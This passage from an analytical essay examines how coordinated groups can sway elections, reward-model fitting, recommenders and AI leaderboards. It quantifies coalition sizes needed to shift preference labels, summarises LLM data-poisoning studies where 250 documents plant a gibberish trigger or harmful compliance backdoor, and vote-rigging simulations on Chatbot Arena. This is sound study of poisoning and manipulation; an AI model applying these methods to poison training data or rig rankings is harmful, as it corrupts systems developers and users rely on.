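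Even honest rankings may not show how people would vote under another rule. The FairVote figures for plurality come from instant-runoff ballots, and some of the candidates on those ballots might not have run under plurality. Film ratings are further removed from voting, because users choose which films to watch and no group of users has to accept a single winner. Survey respondents do judge politicians, but about 1,000 of them represent an electorate of many millions. Their answers can show which results would be manipulable if their views were typical, but not how many real voters a coalition would need.

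A possible manipulation may also require far more cooperation than anyone could organise. Chamberlin and colleagues calculated what proportion of the voters with both the motive and the ability to help would have had to take part. In the 1976 psychologists' election, it was about 15 per cent under plurality and 92 per cent under maximin. Both rules count as manipulable in that election, but the maximin manipulation would have failed if one in ten of the 2,300 such voters had not taken part.

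A coalition's plan is also much easier to explain to its members under some voting rules than others. In the FairVote elections that are manipulable under plurality or Borda, a simple plan always works, such as ranking the coalition's candidate first and the honest winner last. In more than three quarters of those manipulable under instant-runoff voting, neither that plan nor having all members cast the same ballot is enough. This figure comes from very few elections, but it fits the theory that coalitions often need to divide their votes between a favourite and a decoy.

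Green-Armytage and colleagues expect voting rules with more opportunities for manipulation to be manipulated more, other things being equal, but they say that how often this actually happens is a substantially harder question. A case from the US House of Representatives shows why. In the late 1950s, according to Accurate Democracy, the Democrats had enough votes to pass a bill to increase federal funding for local schools. Republicans proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. Northern Democrats helped them pass it, and Southern Democrats then helped them defeat the amended bill.

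The House had roughly 161 Northern Democrats, 80 Southern Democrats and 160 Republicans. Accurate Democracy suggests that many of the Republicans really preferred the original bill to the amended one, since they often voted against desegregation at other times. If all 160 did, and everyone had voted honestly, the House would have rejected the amendment by 240 to 161 and passed the original bill by 241 to 160. Forty Republicans, or about 2√n, could have changed that result by supporting the amendment. But even with every representative's vote on record, nobody can prove that the Republicans voted against their real preferences.

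## From electing a winner to fitting a reward model

An election has one winner, so a coalition either changes the result or has no effect. A reward model gives every answer a score, and an AI system trained on those scores can shift slightly towards one answer while still sometimes giving the other. How large a coalition must be to matter therefore depends on how strongly the system responds to small differences between scores.

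### The reward gap between two answers

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the model predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent.

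A label is the record of one annotator's choice between two answers. To fit the rewards, developers minimise the logistic loss, which is the sum of

ln(1 + e^(−g))

over all labels. Here g is the reward of the answer that the annotator chose minus the reward of the one she rejected. A label adds almost nothing to the loss if the chosen answer already has a much higher reward, and a lot if it has a much lower one.

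Suppose a pair of answers is isolated, meaning that no labels on other answers affect their rewards. If a share p of annotators prefer A, and A's reward exceeds B's by g, the average loss per label is

p × ln(1 + e^(−g)) + (1 − p) × ln(1 + e^g).

The slope of this expression is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the actual share. Solving for the gap gives

g = ln(p/(1 − p)).

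This is the two-answer case of an equation that Halpern and colleagues give for any number of answers. The gap is 0 for an even split and 0.41 for a 60 to 40 split.

### A thousand coordinated labels among a million

The model, the loss and the formula for the gap are published results. What they imply for a coalition is an original calculation.

Suppose a million annotators each label the same isolated pair, and each answer gets 500,000 labels. If a coalition then adds 1,000 labels for A, the gap rises from 0 to ln(501,000/500,000), or about 0.002.

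Chance alone moves the gap by about as much. If each honest annotator is equally likely to choose either answer, the fitted gap has a standard error of 2/√n, which is also 0.002 for a million labels. A small coalition of B moves the gap by about 2B/n, or B/√n standard errors, so B/√n plays the same role as in a two-option election. With 1,000 coordinated labels in a million, A gets the higher reward 84 per cent of the time, as often as a bloc of 1,000 gets its preferred result in a coin-toss election of the same size.

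The reward gap then has to affect the language model. Developers usually train the model to earn a high reward minus a penalty for changing too much. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities of giving each answer have moved from those of a reference model, typically the version from before this stage of training. Halpern and colleagues give the formula for the best possible result of this training. It implies that the odds of A over B become

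(odds in the reference model) × e^(g/β).

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a stronger response to the rewards. (Halpern and colleagues write the penalty as 1/β, so a β of 0.1 here is 10 in their notation.)

With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.002 multiplies the odds by e^0.02, an increase of about 2 per cent. The next table assumes that the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. Except in the second column, it also assumes that the honest annotators split exactly evenly.

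| Coordinated labels | Chance that A gets the higher reward | Reward gap | Odds of A over B multiplied by | Probability of A rather than B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 0.002 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 0.006 | 1.06 | 51.5% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 0.020 | 1.22 | 54.9% |
| 50,000 | practically 100% | 0.095 | 2.6 | 72% |

A coalition of 3,000 is almost certain to put its answer first in the ranking, but users would hardly notice a change in how often the system gives that answer. A coalition of 50,000 has a large effect on what users see.

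### Picking the top answer or responding gradually

Some systems generate several answers and return only the one with the highest reward. A coalition that wants to control such a system only has to put its answer first, however narrowly, so √n is the relevant scale. In a system that responds gradually, the coalition multiplies the odds by

(1 + 2B/n)^(1/β),

which depends on the coalition's size only through B/n, its labels as a share of the honest ones. The next table compares the two scales as the number of labels grows.

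| Honest labels on the comparison | Coalition that puts its answer first 98% of the time | Coalition that doubles the odds when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 360 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 36,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 20,000 | 3,600,000 |

In the last column, the coalition is always about 3.6 per cent as large as the honest group. Collecting more labels therefore protects a gradual system against a coalition of fixed size, but not against one that grows in proportion to the number of annotators. When a comparison has only a few hundred labels, √n is a large share of them, so the distinction matters little in practice.

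The penalty determines how gradual the response is. If β were 0.002 instead of 0.1, a coalition of 1,000 among a million would multiply the odds by 2.7 instead of 1.02. A system behaves much like an election when β is at most about 2/√n, because chance differences in the reward gap can then change its behaviour substantially. Repeated training can have the same effect as a small β. If developers retrain the model on the same rewards, using the latest version as the reference each time, every round multiplies the odds by a further 1.02, so the odds double after 35 rounds.

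Developers can also make a gradual system more like an election before they fit any rewards. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI developers replace annotators' individual labels with the majority's choice. If a million labels become a single verdict, the fitted reward reflects which answer won but not by how much, and √n is again the relevant scale. Small panels have a milder effect. Suppose 5 per cent of annotators belong to a coalition for A and the rest are evenly divided. Then 52.5 per cent of individual annotators choose A, and 54.7 per cent of five-person panels choose it by majority. With β = 0.1, using the panels' verdicts instead of individual labels increases the coalition's effect on the odds from a factor of 2.7 to 6.5.

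Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that Halpern and colleagues describe, uses no rewards and instead trains the model to produce answers that annotators would prefer to those of any competing model. Without a penalty for changing too much, the trained model always gives the Condorcet winner, if there is one. The relevant scale for a coalition's size is therefore again √n when the comparison is contested.

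When honest annotators lean towards one answer, their lean protects a system that returns only the top answer, just as it protects an election, but it doesn't protect a gradual system. Even if 51 per cent of a million annotators prefer B, 1,000 extra labels for A raise the odds of A by about 0.2 per cent. A coalition therefore doesn't need a close contest to have some influence on a gradual system.

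A gradual response also need not be proportional. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to see information about a grant for low-income students. If 80 per cent of labels favour other content, the reward gap is ln 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds against mentioning the grant by about a million, so the preference of the other 20 per cent has almost no effect.

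A truly proportional response exists in one setting. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study models that choose between two answers with exactly the probabilities that the fitted rewards predict. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the questions in training and in use have the same distribution. They prove that the model's overall effect on people's welfare is then the same as if it answered each question by picking an annotator at random and following her choice. In the isolated example, following a random annotator would raise the probability of A from 50 to 50.05 per cent with 1,000 extra labels, and to 52.4 per cent with 50,000. A penalty with a small β makes the response to extra labels much sharper.

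### How many labels bear on a comparison

A data set with a million labels may contain only 400 on any one comparison. For an isolated pair, only those 400 count, so the relevant square root is 20 rather than 1,000. Twenty coordinated labels move the gap from 0 to ln(220/200), or 0.095, as much as 50,000 labels would among a million. But the standard error is 0.1, so with β = 0.1 chance alone could easily multiply or divide the odds by 2.7. An outsider looking at this comparison by itself could not tell whether the result was due to a coalition or to luck.

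Few pairs in a real data set are isolated. A reward model has to score answers nobody has labelled, so it relies on features that many answers share, such as length or politeness. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and developers fit only the weights. Halpern and colleagues call this a convenient special case, since in many systems the features also change during training.

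Shared features make it harder to say how many labels a comparison has. One measure is the effective number of labels, which is the number that would give the same standard error on an isolated pair. Suppose there are a million labels and 100 features, the answers in each comparison differ at random on every feature, and honest annotators are evenly divided on all comparisons. The fitted gap for any pair then has a standard error of about 0.02, the same as for an isolated pair with 10,000 labels. In this example, the effective number is the total number of labels divided by the number of features.

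How much power this gives a coalition depends on whether it can choose what to label. If it can label its target pair repeatedly, 100 labels are enough to move the gap by one standard error, since 100 is the square root of 10,000. If the developer assigns comparisons at random, the coalition can only pick whichever answer has more in common with the one it wants to promote. Most of these labels have little effect on the gap, so in this example the coalition needs about 1,250 of them to move it as far, more than ten times as many. That is 1.25 times the square root of the size of the whole data set. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that attackers have a similar advantage on public leaderboards that rank AI models by users' votes if they vote only on comparisons involving their target.

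The coalition's labels also affect pairs other than the target pair. Suppose the answers in another pair differ in the same direction as the target pair on 75 of the 100 features and in the opposite direction on 25. The labels then move that pair's gap half as much as they move the target pair's, even though nobody in the coalition has labelled it. A group that cares about one kind of answer may therefore change others that it has never considered.

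When answers share features, a fitted model can give answer A a lower reward than answer B even if every annotator prefers A. Luise Ge and others proved this in a theorem that Halpern and colleagues recount. It can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the labels on other pairs may outweigh the labels on A and B. A coalition could in principle exploit this by labelling comparisons that its opponents think are unimportant, although the theorem does not show how often a data set would allow it.

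Repeated labels reduce the number of independent opinions. Suppose a million labels on a contested comparison come from 10,000 annotators who each give 100 labels and never change their answer. The lead then has a standard deviation of 10,000 labels, compared with 1,000 if every label were independent. The same happens when voters vote in blocs of 100. To match that standard deviation, a coalition whose members also give 100 labels each needs 100 members, the square root of the number of annotators. When each person is consistent, the number of people is therefore more informative than the number of labels.

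Counting people is difficult if one person can open several accounts. Social choice theory calls a rule false-name-proof if nobody benefits from doing this. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes this property as relevant to voting over the internet but irrelevant to a meeting where people raise their hands. Fitting a reward model to pooled labels isn't false-name-proof, because every additional account adds labels. A coalition's size B is then the number of accounts it controls, which may be far larger than its membership.

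Conitzer and colleagues also suggest that developers might give some annotators more weight, for example because they are more experienced or less influenced by others. Suppose 10,000 of a million annotators have a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1. The standard deviation of the weighted lead is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or about 1,410. To match it, a coalition needs about 1,410 ordinary annotators but only 141 heavily weighted ones. Weighting therefore makes the data safer from coalitions of ordinary annotators but gives a coalition a smaller group to infiltrate.

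Filtering can help or hurt a coalition. If developers identified and removed 90 per cent of a coalition's 50,000 labels, its effect on the odds would fall from a factor of 2.6 to about 1.1. But suppose they discard annotators who give inconsistent answers, and this removes half of the honest labels and none of the coalition's. There are then only 500,000 honest labels to the coalition's 50,000, and the factor rises to 6.2. This could happen because coordinated annotators can easily be more consistent than honest ones.

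All of these counts assume a fixed set of comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig on how feedback differs from voting. One difference they identify is that the model changes as developers collect data. The answers that annotators compare may therefore change too, and so may the effective number of labels on any pair.

### Reward fitting as a Borda count

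Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that reward fitting ranks answers by their Borda count. They define an answer's Borda count as the average probability that annotators prefer it to another answer. Their proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give any answer any reward. In a small simulation they ran, the fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace versions of the result to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

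The proof extends the calculation for one pair. When the loss is at its minimum, an answer's predicted probability of winning, averaged over its rivals, must equal the share of annotators who prefer it to each rival, averaged the same way. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by average share.

The nine residents choosing between a library, a park and a rink illustrate this if each of them labels all three pairs. The rink wins 5 of its 9 labels against the library and 6 of 9 against the park. Overall, it wins 61 per cent of its labels, while the library and the park each win 44 per cent. The fitted rewards are 0.45 for the rink and 0 for both the library and the park. Five of the nine residents prefer the park to the library, so fitting that pair alone would put the park ahead by ln(5/4), or 0.22, but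 the labels involving the rink cancel that lead.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences under the Borda rule, so annotators may have one too. Annotators have no such incentive when there are only two answers to compare, as in an election with two options. With a third answer, an annotator who prefers A can also hurt B by claiming to prefer C to B.

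Suppose each pair among A, B and C has a million labels. Annotators are evenly divided between A and B, and 90 per cent prefer each of them to C. If 10,000 supporters of A falsely choose C over B, B's share against C falls from 90 to 89 per cent. B's reward then falls about 0.017 below A's, even though no label comparing the two has changed. With β = 0.1, this raises the odds of A over B by about 18 per cent. Persuading 10,000 supporters of B to choose A instead would have moved the gap twice as far, because it would have raised A's average share as well as lowering B's. About 1,100 false labels would move the gap by one standard error, so the number this tactic needs to affect the ranking is again on the scale of √n.

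Wojtowicz and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that reward fitting becomes strategyproof (nobody can gain by misreporting) as annotators get closer to choosing their preferred answer every time. The results differ because the systems use the rewards differently. In their setting, the model also has to choose between B and C, and the false labels make it choose C more often. Supporters of A prefer B to C, and this loss always outweighs what they gain elsewhere. If the system only returns its top answer, C never appears and the false labels do them no harm. A coalition therefore has more reason to mislabel when the system picks a winner than when it responds in proportion to the labels.

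The choice of which answers to compare can matter as much as the labels. Conitzer and colleagues warn that the Borda count is very sensitive to clones, which are options that compare almost identically with all the others. Suppose 51 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, and the developer adds a slightly worse copy of B. Everyone prefers B to its copy, and 51 per cent prefer A to both. A's average share across its comparisons stays at 51 per cent, but B's rises from 49 to 74.5 per cent, so B gets the highest reward although every label is honest. Halpern and colleagues consider near-copies especially likely in this setting, because language models often generate the same answer in different words. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but its success depends on how the developer measures closeness.

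### Can a learning method make honesty the best policy?

Annotators who give numerical ratings can exaggerate them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one annotator thinks an answer deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6, so the average is 5 if she rates honestly. If she gives it a 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to her real opinion. The median is 6 either way. If she only wants to move the result towards her real opinion, she can never gain by misreporting it under a median rule.

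*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to reward learning. It first shows that two existing methods for annotators with different preferences are not strategyproof. In one of its examples, the system chooses the answer with the highest total reward for two annotators, the first of whom cares only about brevity and the second only about detail. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on detail. If both annotators report honestly, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first pretends to dislike detail as strongly as she likes brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises her own benefit from 1/2 to 3/4.

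They also show that in the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can destroy almost all of the group's benefit. In their example, everyone else weakly prefers the same answer, and the dishonest annotator reports a preference strong enough to match all of theirs combined. This weakness affects methods that add up estimates of how strongly each person prefers an answer. When developers instead pool all labels and fit one reward, one annotator has no more influence than her labels give her.

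Complete protection against dishonesty can greatly reduce total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with n annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/n of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. The proof treats answers as options in an election and applies Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem, together with a version for rules that use chance. In the hardest case, every annotator has a different favourite, but all share a second choice that they like almost as much. Choosing it would be nearly ideal, but a strategyproof method rarely does. We can infer little from the bound about ordinary data, where annotators' favourites often coincide.

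Their own method gives up a little protection in exchange for better results. It estimates how much each annotator values each feature and takes the median for every feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic values that the data allow. They assume that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. If each annotator gives T labels and there are d features, the most that one annotator can gain by misreporting is of order √(d/T), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well her comparisons cover the system's possible behaviour. When everyone is honest, the loss of average welfare is at most of order

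√(d/n) + n√(d/T),

where the second term has a similar coverage factor and both bounds leave out constants and logarithms.

With 100 annotators and ten features, and ignoring the omitted factors, each annotator would have to give ten million labels to bring the guarantee's second term down to 0.1. This is only an upper bound, so the method may do much better in practice. But the bound gives no useful guarantee for data sets in which thousands of people give a few labels each.

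Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategyproofness for one annotator at a time, so their guarantee doesn't cover coalitions. Suppose each of a million honest annotators is independently as likely to consider a feature good as bad, and the method knows their preferences exactly. The median then matches the majority's preference, and the system moves as far as it can in that direction. A coalition of 3,000 can decide which side has the majority 99.7 per cent of the time. Using the median prevents its members from gaining by exaggerating, but a coalition of order √n is again large enough to change the result on a contested feature.

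A random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen annotator, has no such threshold. A coalition that makes up 0.1 per cent of the annotators decides 0.1 per cent of cases, whether or not the others are evenly divided. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this method is strategyproof in their setting and that a single model can at least approximately reproduce its average effects. In the worst case, when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, the method can perform arbitrarily badly. In the data they examined, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers, it lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare.

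## Experiments with coordinated contributors to AI systems

Researchers have tested coordinated groups on text classifiers, song recommenders, language models and public rankings of AI systems. Some groups needed a fixed number of contributions, however much other data there was, and others needed a certain share of the data. Which they needed depended mainly on how much honest data conflicted with their contributions. A group should need about √n contributions only where the honest data is almost evenly divided.

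### A bound based on the coalition's share

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues studied people who agree to change the data they give to a company. In their main example, the company trains a classifier, a model that labels items such as résumés or videos. The coalition wants the classifier to give a chosen label to any item that carries a certain mark. The coalition's success, S, is the share of new items that would get the chosen label if they carried the mark.

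Suppose the classifier always picks the most common label it has seen for each kind of item. If the coalition supplies a share α of all the data, then

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ × Δ.

Here ξ is the share of honest items that already carry the mark. Among those items, Δ is the largest lead, as a proportion, that any other label has over the coalition's. (The full bound has a further term for imperfect classifiers, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in a 2024 revision.)

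The bound becomes simpler in terms of numbers of people. If a coalition of B faces n honest contributors, (1 − α)/α equals n/B. Writing K for the number of honest items that carry the mark, which is ξ × n, gives

S ≥ 1 − ΔK/B.

The product ΔK is the lead against the coalition. If the mark has only one form, the coalition succeeds completely once B exceeds ΔK, just as a bloc of added votes must exceed the lead in an election. If the mark has many forms, the coalition's items may be badly spread among them, and B must be 10ΔK to guarantee 90 per cent success.

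For example, suppose 1,000 of a million honest items carry the mark and the rival label leads among them by 50 percentage points, or 500 items. The bound then guarantees 90 per cent success to a coalition of 5,000. If no honest item carries the mark, the lead is zero and the bound guarantees success to a coalition of any size.

### How honest opposition sets the scale

For their bound, Hardt and colleagues assume there is so much data that chance has no effect. In a real data set, the lead among K independent honest items usually differs from its expected value by about √K. A coalition must therefore overcome an expected lead of ΔK, give or take √K. The next table shows how many members it needs for a 95 per cent chance of success when there are two possible labels. The figure for a rare trigger comes from experiments with language models.

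| Honest data on the coalition's target | Needed against a million honest items | Needed against 100 million | Grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as with a rare trigger | a few hundred | a few hundred | fixed number |
| All of it, evenly divided | 1,600 | 16,000 | √n |
| All of it, leaning 51–49 against the coalition | 21,600 | 2,016,000 | n |

With a rare trigger, the coalition has no opposing labels to outnumber and needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern. The cases in the other two rows work like an election. If honest contributors are closely split on a comparison, their labels nearly cancel out, but if they lean against the coalition, the margin it must overcome grows with the amount of data.

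Hardt and colleagues also prove a bound for models that minimise a convex loss, as a simple reward model does. For an isolated comparison on which honest raters are evenly divided, the bound agrees with the reward-gap calculation that a coalition needs a fixed share of the labels to create a gap of a given size.

### Résumés and cars

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory on 29,783 résumés from freelancers. They used 25,000 of them to train a language model to predict each person's skills. In more than 2,000 training runs, they varied the share of résumés a coalition controlled. They then placed the coalition's mark on all the test résumés and counted how often the model predicted the skill the coalition had chosen.

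When members could change both the text and the label of their own résumés, the coalition consistently succeeded with fewer than 125 members, or 0.5 per cent. Almost no other résumés contained the coalition's mark, so there was little conflicting data. More rounds of training made small coalitions more effective, which suggests that the remaining size requirement depended on how quickly the model learned.

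When members could change only the text, the coalition needed about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the chosen label. For three labels of different popularity, this was about 1, 2 and 5 per cent of the whole data set, or roughly 250, 500 and 1,250 résumés. The number needed therefore rose roughly in proportion to the number of résumés with the label. Even then, the model included the coalition's label among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. The coalition succeeded much more often when Hardt and colleagues randomised some of the training labels, which weakened the competing evidence. This supports the view that opposition matters as well as size.

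The résumé experiment used data sets of only one size, so its results cannot show whether a coalition whose members can also change labels needs a fixed number of members or a fixed share of the data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) examined a case with strong opposition and a much larger data set. The simulated platform had a million customers who rated cars as excellent, good, average or poor. A coalition wanted certain sport utility vehicles to be labelled poor, although excellent was the most common label for every vehicle of that kind.

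The coalition succeeded with just under 5 per cent of the customers, or nearly 50,000 people. When it only wanted to prevent the label "excellent", about 3 per cent was enough. The theoretical guarantee required around 10 per cent in both cases. Success rose in steps because the lead among honest customers was larger for some versions of the car than for others, so the coalition overcame these leads one at a time as it grew.

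Square roots do appear in this guarantee, but they concern what the coalition knows. Members can see only their own data and must estimate everyone else's. If they pool k records, their estimate of a proportion is too low by more than

√(ln(1/δ)/(2k))

with a probability of at most δ. For 10,000 records and a δ of 5 per cent, this is about 1.2 percentage points. The same share of a larger platform contains more people, who can make better estimates. Gauthier and colleagues therefore found stronger guarantees for a given share when they increased the number of customers from 500,000 to two million, and suggest that large platforms may be more exposed. But better estimates don't remove the honest lead, which still grows with the number of customers.

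Poor estimates can also make a coalition too cautious. When Gauthier and colleagues chose "excellent" as the target, it won every time without any help, but a small coalition relying on the guarantee would still have concluded that it might fail. Gauthier and colleagues also assume that members resemble everyone else. They point out that opponents of sport utility vehicles probably own fewer of them, so the opponents' pooled data may be a poor guide to what other customers submit.

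### Songs and competing groups

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested whether fans could promote a new song by adding it to their own playlists. They took a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had used and trained it on a million Spotify playlists. The coalitions controlled 10 to 20,000 playlists. The researchers measured the share of other playlists for which the system recommended the song, then divided it by the coalition's share of the data. They call the result amplification.

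| Playlists in the coalition | Amplification with coordinated placement | Amplification with random placement | Playlists that got the song, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22.8 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 16.4 | 3.4 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 10.7 | 4.3 | 2.1% |

Fans who agreed only on the song had no effect with 200 playlists. Those who also agreed on where to place it had a disproportionately large effect, because they could concentrate on parts of the data with few competing playlists. A coalition ten times as large reached between four and five times as many listeners, and no threshold was visible. With 20,000 playlists and a different method of coordination, amplification was about 10, so roughly one playlist in five got the song. Because the total number of playlists stayed fixed, these results show how influence grows with the coalition but not how it would shrink as a platform grew.

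The strongest results assume that the fans know how common each song is in the training data. When they instead estimated this from public streaming counts, a coalition of 1 per cent kept more than 85 per cent of its amplification, and one of 0.1 per cent kept about half. The system's other recommendations hardly changed in quality, so the company might have little reason to notice.

A coalition that uses a rare mark can still face opposition if another coalition uses the same mark to promote a different label. *Sync or Sink* (2025) extends Hardt and colleagues' bound to two groups. If both use the same mark, which no honest item carries, but want different labels, the first group's guaranteed success with an ideal classifier is 1 − B₂/B₁, where B₁ is its own size and B₂ is the other group's. This guarantee is 50 per cent if the other group is half as large and zero if the groups are equal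 in size. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) likewise finds that success depends on the groups' sizes and whether they want the same label.

### Harmful documents in language-model training

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of how the requirement grows. The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. They measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the phrase.

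The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The number of documents needed therefore grew by at most a factor of 2.5 between the smallest and largest models. It would have grown more than fourfold if it rose with the square root of the training data, and more than 20-fold if it were a constant share of the data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

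Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. They tried to make the models comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. When they increased the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the absolute number of harmful examples. Under a √n rule, the attack would have needed ten times as many harmful examples.

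These results concern behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, so ordinary training text contains almost nothing that contradicts it. They don't imply that 250 documents could change a model's answer to a common question. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a model into a finished assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Because the attack requires a certain number of documents rather than people, a single contributor might be able to carry it out alone.

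### Corrupted preference data

Reward models can also learn hidden triggers. Souly and colleagues describe two studies that found such attacks feasible. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr corrupted the human preference data used to fit a reward model, and Tingchen Fu and others built a benchmark that covers several kinds of preference learning. But Souly and colleagues note that no previous study of this later stage of training examined how success changes with the mixture of clean and corrupted data. Many reported only the corrupted share, so they don't show whether the same number of corrupted labels would work in a larger data set.

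A trigger in preference data should behave like the triggers in Souly and colleagues' experiments, since honest raters would almost never label answers that contain it. But in a contested comparison, honest raters supply labels on both sides. To test for a √n threshold, researchers would have to vary the number of honest labels on such a comparison while keeping them evenly divided, and record how often a coalition's answer got the higher reward. None of the experiments with classifiers, songs or triggers did this.

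### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Public rankings of AI models are more like elections. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and ranks the models by score, however small the gaps between them.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many votes a dishonest group would need to change the top five places. The researchers worked with the site's developers and ran their tests on a simulated copy of the ranking. They assumed the group could recognise its target model 95 per cent of the time. For each pair of neighbouring models, the next table compares the votes needed to move the lower one up past the higher one with the votes needed to move the higher one down past the lower one.

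| Neighbouring places | Model with fewer honest votes | Added votes to move it | Model with more honest votes | Added votes to move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14,514 | 557 | 20,071 | 696 |
| 2 and 3 | 20,071 | 454 | 77,509 | 903 |
| 3 and 4 | 19,307 | 1,236 | 77,509 | 3,125 |
| 4 and 5 | 19,307 | 163 | 47,703 | 322 |

In every pair, the model with more honest votes was harder to move. The gap between the scores mattered even more. Moving the fourth model up one place took nearly eight times as many votes as moving it down one, although it had the same 19,307 honest votes in both cases. There are too few figures to show whether the number of votes needed grows like √n, as it should between equally good models, or like n, as it should when visitors prefer one of them, and each pair also compares a move up with a move down.

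*Leaderboard Hacking* used more than 100,000 votes on 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes. With up to 10,000, some gained as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 gained more than ten. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they had already been in more comparisons. Adding ten copies of another model could also raise a target model by up to 15 places, so the number of dishonest voters does not fully measure the risk.

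*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulation, which started with about 1.5 million honest votes on 129 models. Adding a few hundred votes could improve a model's rank, and adding 20,000 raised the tested models by about ten places on average. When a group voted only on comparisons that included its target model, the target rose about four places, because it rarely appeared. Votes on comparisons between other models also helped, since Bradley–Terry scores depend on all the comparisons.

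Min and colleagues then let honest visitors cast up to 100,000 further votes at the same time, and the target ended only about one place lower than it otherwise would have. This is weak evidence that a dishonest group can withstand honest voting, because the extra votes enlarged the honest data by less than 7 per cent and would have made little difference under either a √n or a proportional rule.

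Some places in a ranking may depend on far fewer votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) considers removing existing votes, much as an auditor would examine the margin of victory. A very small margin shows that the result is fragile, but not that a group could have known in advance which votes to change.

### Measured against the square root

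The next table compares the size of each successful group with the square root of the amount of honest data. For the harmful documents, the number of ordinary documents is estimated by assuming that both kinds are about the same length, which gives about 155 million ordinary documents for the largest model.

| Experiment | Honest items | Size of the group | Multiple of √n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
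| Harmful documents | 155 million | 250 | 0.02 | Gibberish after a trigger |
| Song promotion | 1 million | 200 | 0.2 | Song recommended for 0.5% of playlists |
| Résumés, text and label | 25,000 | under 125 | under 0.8 | Near-complete control of marked résumés |
| *Leaderboard Hacking* | 100,000 | under 2,000 | under 6.3 | Two or three places gained |
| Min and colleagues | 1.5 million | 20,000 | 16 | About ten places gained |
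| Car ratings | 950,000 | just under 50,000 | 50 | "Poor" replaces "excellent" |

The multiples of √n, where n is the size of the whole data set, range from 0.02 to 50, so √n is a poor guide to what a coalition can do. The résumé result is fairly close to √n, but probably by coincidence, since the coalition faced almost no opposition from honest contributors. The small multiples come from targets that other contributors rarely addressed, and the largest comes from a target on which they strongly disagreed with the coalition. The multiples for rankings are in between because neighbouring models often have similar scores.

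The goals also differ. Gaining ten places means passing ten rivals, which is harder than deciding one even contest. Getting recommended for one playlist in 200 is a much smaller achievement than controlling nearly every marked résumé.

### Defences and attempts in systems that people use

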